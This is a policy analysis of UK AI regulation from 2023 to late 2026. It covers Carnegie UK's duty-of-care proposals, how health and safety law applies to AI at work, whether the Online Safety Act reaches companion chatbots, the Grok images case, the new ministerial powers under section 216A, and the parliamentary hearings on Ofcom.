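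The charity agreed with the government that a new AI regulator would cause confusion, but it doubted that the existing ones could do the work. Ofcom had about 1,000 staff and had permission to recruit 300 more for online safety alone. The Treasury would cover the cost until Ofcom could charge fees to the largest companies. The White Paper contained nothing similar for other regulators' work on AI, although some of them had to follow public sector pay scales and found it hard to recruit people with AI skills. Carnegie UK proposed a one-off increase in funding for the larger regulators, followed by charges to AI suppliers for work on risk assessment.

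Regulators also needed legal powers to share what they learned. The government relied on the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, an informal group that includes Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. Carnegie UK respected the forum's research but pointed out that it had no statutory powers and that most sector regulators were outside it. When Lord Clement-Jones tried to amend the Online Safety Bill on this point in May 2023, the minister, Lord Parkinson, replied that Ofcom could already share information with several named regulators under the Communications Act 2003. That arrangement may have been adequate for social media, but AI is a harder case because a hospital, a bank and a recruitment agency might all use the same faulty model under different regulators.

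Finally, the charity objected to the government's choice of whom to involve in AI policy. It found few references to civil society in the White Paper and many to how pleased industry was. The government recruited for its £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce with an online form that its AI adviser shared on social media, and it invited only people with technical skills. When the Lords committee asked in September why the taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist or civil society representative, the chair could name only a medical professional. Carnegie UK contrasted this with the Warnock inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology, a multidisciplinary review that had helped a controversial science advance with public consent.

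### Precaution without prohibition

Carnegie UK's alternative to "wait and see" came from the Inter-Departmental Liaison Group on Risk Assessment (ILGRA), a body of government risk specialists. ILGRA published its version of the precautionary principle in 2002, after public alarms over BSE, or "mad cow disease", and genetically modified food. The principle applies when two conditions hold, judged on the best scientific advice available in the time for making a decision:

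1. There is good reason to believe that harm may occur to human, animal or plant health, or to the environment.
2. The consequences or their likelihood are so uncertain that nobody can assess the risk with enough confidence to inform the decision.

The precautionary principle is meant to prompt a decision despite uncertainty, according to *予防原則*, a Japanese translation of ILGRA's paper. The decision need not be a ban. Carnegie UK stressed that a possibly harmful activity could go ahead "at risk" while a regulator supervised it and responded to early evidence.

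A strict ban would have kept a company's new chatbot off the market in 2023 until the company proved it safe. Under the White Paper, the company could have released it, and regulators would have watched for problems within their existing remits. Carnegie UK's approach would also have allowed the release, but the company would first have had to assess and reduce the foreseeable risks, and a regulator could have demanded changes on early signs of harm, without waiting for proof that the chatbot had caused it.

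Carnegie UK noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had called for the precautionary principle to apply to AI. The principle was also still official guidance. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which reviews the government's impact assessments, refers departments to ILGRA's paper but leaves them to decide whether to invoke the principle.

ILGRA's approach is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. First, ILGRA wrote about health and the environment, so its wording doesn't cover fraud, discrimination or damage to democracy, though Carnegie UK was also worried about harm to society. Second, the approach depends on a supervisor who can see what is happening and intervene. No British regulator had that role for the developers of general-purpose models in 2023, and Carnegie UK did not say which existing regulator should take it.

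### The government's reasons for waiting

The government had a better case than "wait and see" suggests. The same model can summarise a novel or help a doctor make a diagnosis, with very different risks, so ministers wanted to regulate each use through the bodies that understood it. They expected to learn from experience and adapt the rules. They thought specific regulation of the large general-purpose models, whose abilities were changing month by month, "would be premature".

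Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser until 2023, had supplied some of the reasoning in his review of how to regulate digital technologies. The government summarised his finding as a warning that "rushed attempts to regulate AI too early would risk stifling innovation". Carnegie UK accused the review of abandoning years of practice in managing scientific risk. It particularly disliked Vallance's proposal to shift the burden of proof on drones away from their operators, because the operators create the risk.

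In its February 2024 response to the White Paper consultation, the government kept the principles non-statutory, asked leading regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April, and promised £10 million to improve regulators' skills and tools. It also accepted that developers of the most capable general-purpose systems would probably need binding requirements once the risks were better understood. This brought the government somewhat closer to Carnegie UK's position on both funding and law, though £10 million shared among many regulators is modest compared with 300 new posts at Ofcom alone.

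The argument about timing is persuasive against detailed technical rules, which might have been obsolete within a year, but much less so against a general duty, which leaves the choice of tests to the company. Timing is still a problem for a general duty, because an inspector has to judge whether a company's tests were good enough, and in 2023 there was no settled way of testing a large language model for safety. The duty would have forced companies to work on that problem sooner, but it would not have given anyone a way to tell when they had solved it.

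### One model in a warehouse and at home

Suppose a software firm uses an AI developer's general-purpose model to build a system that steers vehicles around a warehouse and sets the pace for the people picking goods. If section 6 applies, the firm must test the system, for instance with people walking across the vehicles' routes, and tell the warehouse operator what conditions it tested for. If the firm later learns that the vehicles fail to detect someone crouching, it must warn the operator, which has its own duty to assess and control the risks to its staff. After an accident, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can ask both companies what they did without first working out why the model behaved as it did.

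Even here, other law imposes many of the duties. HSE applies section 6 only where no more specific product safety law does. Separate regulations cover most new machinery and require the manufacturer to compile a technical file and declare that the product conforms. Section 6 would still cover a distributor, or a company that hired the vehicles out. It is least clear whether it would cover the original AI developer, which could argue that it never intended its model as a component of warehouse equipment. Section 6 also protects only health and safety, so if the system gave worse shifts to workers of one ethnic group, they would have to rely on equality law.

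If one of the pickers goes home, asks the same model in a phone app how to treat a sore back, and follows dangerous advice, Carnegie UK's economic argument applies in full, because the developer is the same and the harm again falls on someone else. Section 6 does not apply, because the app is not an article for use at work and the picker is not working. (An employee using a work system at home would still be at work, so the boundary depends on the activity rather than the building.) Lawyers might try section 3, which protects outsiders from the effects of a company's work, but none of the three submissions makes that argument. Carnegie UK pointed to consumer protection, data protection and the Online Safety Bill, whose application to chatbots was later disputed.

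The submissions therefore make two proposals without clearly separating them. Enforcing the 1974 Act against dangerous AI at work needs inspectors, money and guidance, but little new law. Making a similar duty the baseline for AI everywhere would need a new Act of Parliament, even if its title didn't mention AI. The charity's claim that its approach would avoid the need for AI-specific legislation is convincing for AI used at work, but much less so for AI used elsewhere.

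### The position in late 2026

HSE still takes the view Buscombe gave in 2018, that the 1974 Act applies whatever technology a workplace uses. It says employers must therefore assess any use of AI that affects health and safety and control the risk. HSE wants to reach a point where AI risk is "no longer novel", which is very close to what Carnegie UK was asking for. In 2026/27 it plans to publish new guidance on how the law applies to AI, a commitment missing from its December 2025 statement. If the guidance is published on schedule, it will come more than eight years after the parliamentary answer.

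The UK has no general AI law. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026), in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, called the existing law "patchy and confused" and recommended an AI Bill. Like Carnegie UK, it wanted those best able to prevent harm to bear responsibility, and it found that powerful developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers. It also wanted a new AI regulator, which Carnegie UK did not. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the control of the most advanced AI, including the lack of statutory powers to access models.

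Ministers have changed their position less. In December 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra restated the government's view that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at Labour's 2026 conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Days later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and cited the factory inspectorate of 1833 as a precedent. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 2023, Carnegie UK had made the same complaint about existing regulators.

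In October the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Elle Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). These powers would help a regulator enforce a duty of care, but would not create one. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety among the G20 countries, with independent checks on developers and prompt reporting of incidents (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He told MPs that agreement on international principles should come before an AI Bill, and the government has set no timetable for the bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

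## Chatbots and the Online Safety Act in force, 2023 to 2026

The Online Safety Act is the closest the UK has to a duty of care that might protect someone using a chatbot at home. Ministers called it "technology-neutral", and Parliament passed it nearly a year after the release of ChatGPT. Many chatbots still fall outside it, because most of its duties apply only where users can encounter each other's content or search the web, and someone talking to a companion chatbot may be doing neither.

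The gap affects many people. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November, reports that eight in 10 children use chatbots, compared with about two thirds of adults, and that both groups turn to them for companionship.

### Three questions about scope

In February 2022 Woods and Perrin (2022), in *Regulating the future*, checked the draft Bill against the metaverse, a loose name for online worlds where people meet as avatars. They concluded that the regime would "roughly work, with some tweaks". The Bill defined "content" broadly, as anything communicated by an internet service, and required only that another user might encounter it. An avatar moving in view of another user would therefore count.

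They did notice that the Bill's definition of a user left out the service provider, so anything the provider itself built into the environment, including dangerous features, might escape regulation. In 2022 this gap seemed to affect only marginal cases, such as scenery and ready-made avatars. It matters more for chatbots because their replies come almost entirely from the provider's own software.

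Sixteen months later Woods was more doubtful. Woods and Antoniou (2023), in *The Metaverse and Machine Generated Content*, broke the government's assurance that the metaverse was "in scope" into three questions. The regime applies only if the answer to all of them is yes:

1. Does it regulate the service?
2. Does it regulate the content or behaviour?
3. Does that content oblige the provider to do something?

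The analysis in this paper is by Woods and her Essex colleague Alexandros Antoniou. Perrin did not co-write it and does not seem to have commented publicly on how the Act applies to chatbots. Woods and Antoniou thought a user had to be the "motivating force" behind the content, either directly or through a tool such as a bot, so content that the service generated without a user fell outside. They found it unclear how this applied when a user's action triggered a predetermined response from the service. A chatbot's reply is a harder case, because the user asks for it but the company's model generates it.

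The table applies the three questions to the Act as passed.

| | Service | Content | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot posting on a social network | Yes, as a user-to-user service | Yes, unless the network itself controls the bot | Yes, if the post is illegal or harmful to children |
| Chatbot that searches the web | Yes, as a search service | Yes for the results it finds; doubtful for text the model composes | Yes for illegal or harmful results; doubtful for the rest |
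| One-to-one companion | No, unless it also has search or sharing features | No, because no other user can encounter it | None, except age checks if it can produce pornography |

Rei-Anderson (2026), a law lecturer at Edinburgh Napier University, raises the doubts about search in the post *Grokking the Online Safety Act*. The Act's search duties concern what people may encounter in results presented in response to "a search request made by the user". If a chatbot initiates a search itself, the user arguably never made such a request.

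### The warnings of 2023

In February 2023 a peer asked in a written question whether the Bill covered ChatGPT and Google's rival system and, if not, what else would hold the companies responsible. Parkinson (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the government that the Bill covered AI-powered search, and content from AI bots where it "interacts with user-generated content, such as on Twitter". He did not mention chatbots outside those two categories, or any other measure to hold the companies responsible.

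Beeban Kidron then tabled Amendment 125, which the Lords debated on 25 May. It would have treated machine-generated content as user-generated in any of four situations, according to Hansard's *Committee (9th Day)*:

- creating or using it involved interacting with user-generated content
- it took the form or identity of a user
- it was illegal or belonged to the Bill's categories of content harmful to children, or would have done in another format
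- a user had helped to generate it with a prompt or other instruction, "however minimal"

Baroness Harding moved the amendment in Kidron's absence. Her main concern was child abuse. Specialist police officers had told peers that an offender could upload a photograph of a neighbour's child and get realistic abuse images back. She asked the minister to explain any existing coverage in enough detail for a future court to follow. Baroness Fox objected that only large technology companies would have the lawyers and engineers to avoid crippling liability, and that British users might lose access to new products.

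Parkinson replied that the Bill already covered malicious bots on social media and ChatGPT output that users shared. It left out bots controlled by the service provider, such as customer service chatbots, which he called "low risk". Harding said she didn't understand the technical difference between a customer service bot and other bots, but she withdrew the amendment.

Harding was right to be worried, because the exclusion depended on who controlled the bot, not on how dangerous it was. The exclusion applied to both a shop's returns assistant and a companion that plays a teenager's girlfriend, because their providers control them. The amendment's wording on prompts would have helped by treating the companion's replies as user-generated content. But it would not clearly have brought the companion itself into scope, since a product on which users never interact with each other is hard to describe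 as a user-to-user service. Harding had asked about systems with no user-to-user function, and Parkinson did not answer her directly.

### Ofcom's guidance and the Grok images

Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) followed two cases. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Users of a chatbot platform had also made "virtual clones" of dead children, including the British teenagers Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

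Ofcom explained which features bring a chatbot under the Act: group chats, tools for sharing its output with other users, libraries of user-made bots, searches across more than one website, and the ability to generate pornography. User-to-user and search services had to finish their first risk assessments for illegal content by mid-March 2025.

Ofcom also considered anything a user-made bot produces to be user-generated content. Rei-Anderson doubts this, because under the Act content is user-generated only if another user may encounter it, and nobody else sees a private chat. Rei-Anderson's reading fits the wording better. Under that reading, a platform would still have duties concerning the bot's name and persona, which other users can find in the library. But it might have none concerning the replies a teenager receives in private, which may pose most of the danger.

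By December 2025, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had told MPs she was "especially worried" about young people forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots, according to CMS's *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025). On 18 December, Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) stated that the Act does not apply to a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornographic content. Ofcom added that any change to its powers was for government and Parliament to decide.

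People used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of others without their consent and images of child abuse. This caused a scandal, and Ofcom began investigating the social network X in January 2026. In early February it decided against investigating xAI, which provided the standalone Grok app, over the images. X could therefore be answerable for an image posted there, while xAI had no equivalent duty if the same image stayed in the app. As Rei-Anderson notes, Ofcom continued to examine the app's age checks, and the Information Commissioner's Office was reported to be investigating both companies under data protection law.

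The government promised new legislation within two weeks. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said the government's action on Grok had shown that "no platform gets a free pass", as quoted in Government Technology's *New plans to make internet safer for children*.

### What ministers can now do

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026. It adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act, which lets the Secretary of State amend almost any provision of that Act by regulations. The Secretary of State may use this power only to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", the serious crimes for which the Online Safety Act imposes its strictest duties. An AI service is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is a small part of the service, so the definition includes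 one-to-one companion chatbots.

Regulations could require the companion chatbot's provider to assess the risk of illegal content, design its service to reduce that risk, report child abuse material and pay fees towards the cost of regulation. Ofcom could demand information and impose fines. Ministers could exempt particular kinds of service.

This power is very wide. While the Bill was in Parliament, Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* pointed out that ministers would be able to amend any provision of the Act, although the final text protects its definition of harm. Parliament can reject regulations but can't normally amend them. Perrin's 2022 complaint about leaving too much to secondary legislation applies here too.

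Section 216A is also narrow. It covers only illegal content and crime, so it does not deal with emotional dependence or with medical advice that is dangerous but lawful. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) gives material that encourages people to harm or kill themselves as another example of the gap. That example is complicated because deliberately encouraging suicide is already a crime, but a chatbot has no intentions in the eyes of the law, and its developer presumably did not want the result. Under the Act, a service judging a bot's output has to consider the intent of whoever may be assumed to control the bot.

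Lord Allan of Hallam had described this problem in the 2023 debate. An AI system might produce something illegal that neither the user nor the developer intended, leaving no obvious "controlling mind" to hold liable. Section 216A allows ministers to rewrite the Act's provisions on bots. The new provisions could, for instance, treat a bot's words as illegal if they would be illegal had a person written them deliberately. Without such a change, a duty about illegal content might not cover some of the worst conversations.

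The government does not appear to have laid any regulations under section 216A by early December 2026. It must give Parliament a progress report by 31 December unless it lays draft regulations before then. Until regulations take effect, the Act treats a one-to-one companion chatbot as it did in 2023.

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, a separate law that isn't confined to illegal content, lets ministers require services to restrict children's access to the whole service or to particular features. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) reports that the government consulted on minimum ages, time limits and feature restrictions for chatbots, as well as a minimum age for social media. In June, Stanciuc's *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (2026) reported that Starmer's restrictions were expected to extend to chatbots.

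The government's most definite plan is to ban social media for under-16s. It promised the first regulations by the end of 2026 and expects them to take effect in spring 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026). Access rules can keep a 12-year-old away from a badly designed companion chatbot or turn off its riskiest features, but they would do nothing for adults who use the same product.

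### Offences, testing and the problem of dissemination

The House of Lords voted for a tougher measure on 18 March 2026, which would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. According to *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), by the law firm RPC, the offence covered content promoting terrorism, violence, or threats to national security or public safety. For users under 18, it also covered content that the Online Safety Act treats as harmful to children, such as encouragement of eating disorders. Companies would have had to assess and address the risks before releasing a chatbot.

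Lawyers' accounts differ on whether this offence survived. The law firm Wiggin lists it among the Act's provisions. Osborne Clarke describes the Act's new offences in detail without mentioning it, and concludes that the Act only lays the groundwork for regulating chatbots. Osborne Clarke's account is probably right, because the government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. The Act both firms describe does create offences of making or supplying tools that generate child abuse images or fake intimate images. These offences are easier to define because such tools have few innocent uses.

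The Lords' offence would have covered lawful material that harms children, which section 216A does not. But a language model gives unpredictable answers to millions of people, and a criminal court would have had to decide how many bad answers made the product unsafe. A regulator can order a change and then check whether it worked. Woods and Perrin were cautious about prison for directors in 2019, and there is at least as much reason for caution with chatbots.

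Another option is to test chatbots before release, as section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work Act requires for workplace equipment. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists pre-release safety evidence among the gaps in UK law, along with mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous systems. But the committee is concerned with the most capable models, and a companion app can run on an older, weaker one. Users may also become dependent on a chatbot over months of conversation, which is difficult to reproduce in a test.

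Australia is taking a more direct approach. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the lower house has amended a Digital Duty of Care Bill to make services protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence. The amendment concerns how these chatbots are designed, so enforcement would not depend on finding an illegal sentence in a transcript. It does not ban children from using chatbots.

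Rei-Anderson objects that simply adding chatbots to the British Act would not work well, because Parliament designed it to limit the spread of bad content. For example, risk assessments must consider how "easily, quickly and widely" a service may disseminate content. A companion chatbot's reply goes to one person, and a long conversation may do harm even if no single reply is illegal or harmful. Rei-Anderson also sees a risk of overreach. Checking every conversation would invade users' privacy, and a site such as Hugging Face, where people download AI models, might have to assess each model it hosts.

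This is a convincing argument against copying the existing duties word for word. Ministers do not have to do that, since section 216A lets them impose duties "corresponding or similar" to the existing ones. They could require a company to test how its chatbot responds to a suicidal user without requiring it to read everyone's chats. But the regulations would still have to be about illegal content or crime, so Rei-Anderson's point about harm from a whole conversation still applies.

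### Children's exposure to harm and the November 2026 hearing

Extending the Act to chatbots makes more sense if the Act works for the services it already covers, and the early evidence is discouraging. Nine months after the children's safety duties took effect, Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content. Baroness Keeley, chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, put this finding to witnesses on 3 November 2026, according to the committee's transcript, *The Online Safety Act* (2026).

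Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible when the government produced the 2019 White Paper, thought the Act could still achieve its aims. He credited Woods and Perrin with persuading him to choose a duty of care over a list of rules, because a list would be out of date almost immediately. He suggested that exposure might have stayed level because the Act had to keep pace with multiplying harms. That is possible, since the finding does not show what children would have seen without the Act. But someone could defend a law that had achieved nothing in the same way. Under Woods and Perrin's own harm reduction cycle, a company whose measured harm has not fallen must produce a new plan.

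Woods told the committee that the regime was still hard to judge, because the codes had arrived late and enforcement was only beginning. She opposed starting again with a new law because it would give companies a reason to stop complying with the present one. She also admitted making assumptions, perhaps unfounded, about how far Ofcom would go without explicit direction, and said the regulator was perhaps "at sea". Ofcom's codes concentrate on taking down illegal content and checking ages, and she observed that the Act specifically mentions both.

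Wright put more of the blame on Ofcom, which he thought was unwilling to use all its powers. If he is right, ministers can press Ofcom to do more under the current Act. If Ofcom instead acts only on what the Act spells out, Parliament needs to write safe design into the law more firmly, as Perrin had also argued. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons calls the Act very complex and would prefer laws that set objectives. Woods's evidence suggests that objectives alone may not be enough to make a cautious regulator act.

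Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft Bill, complained that Ofcom had told the Lords committee that platforms did not have to look proactively for illegal content, although section 10 of the Act gives them a duty to prevent access to it. He expected companies to search for it without waiting for complaints.

Thirteen days later the government laid before Parliament a new code on proactive technology and amendments to four others. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, told MPs that Ofcom was recommending tools to detect previously unidentified images of child abuse. Ofcom also wanted relevant services to compare uploads with a database of known illegal material and to remove illegal content from children's recommender feeds. These measures partly do what Collins wanted. They still mostly find and remove bad content, and Woods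 has long wanted more attention to how services are designed.

Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that the regulator had added 450 people for online safety and spent a year and a half writing codes, because it could not enforce standards that did not yet exist (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). He said the next phase would focus on changing companies' behaviour, and named X as one that had already changed.

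Ofcom also wants stronger powers. At present it can seek a court order to block a service or cut off its income only while the service is breaking the rules. A site can therefore block British users when Ofcom takes action and reopen to them later. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to the Lords committee, suggests allowing orders in advance against such sites, and orders against companies that do not pay their fines. Because the court process would still be slow, the letter also raises the possibility of letting Ofcom itself order temporary measures in urgent cases, with safeguards.
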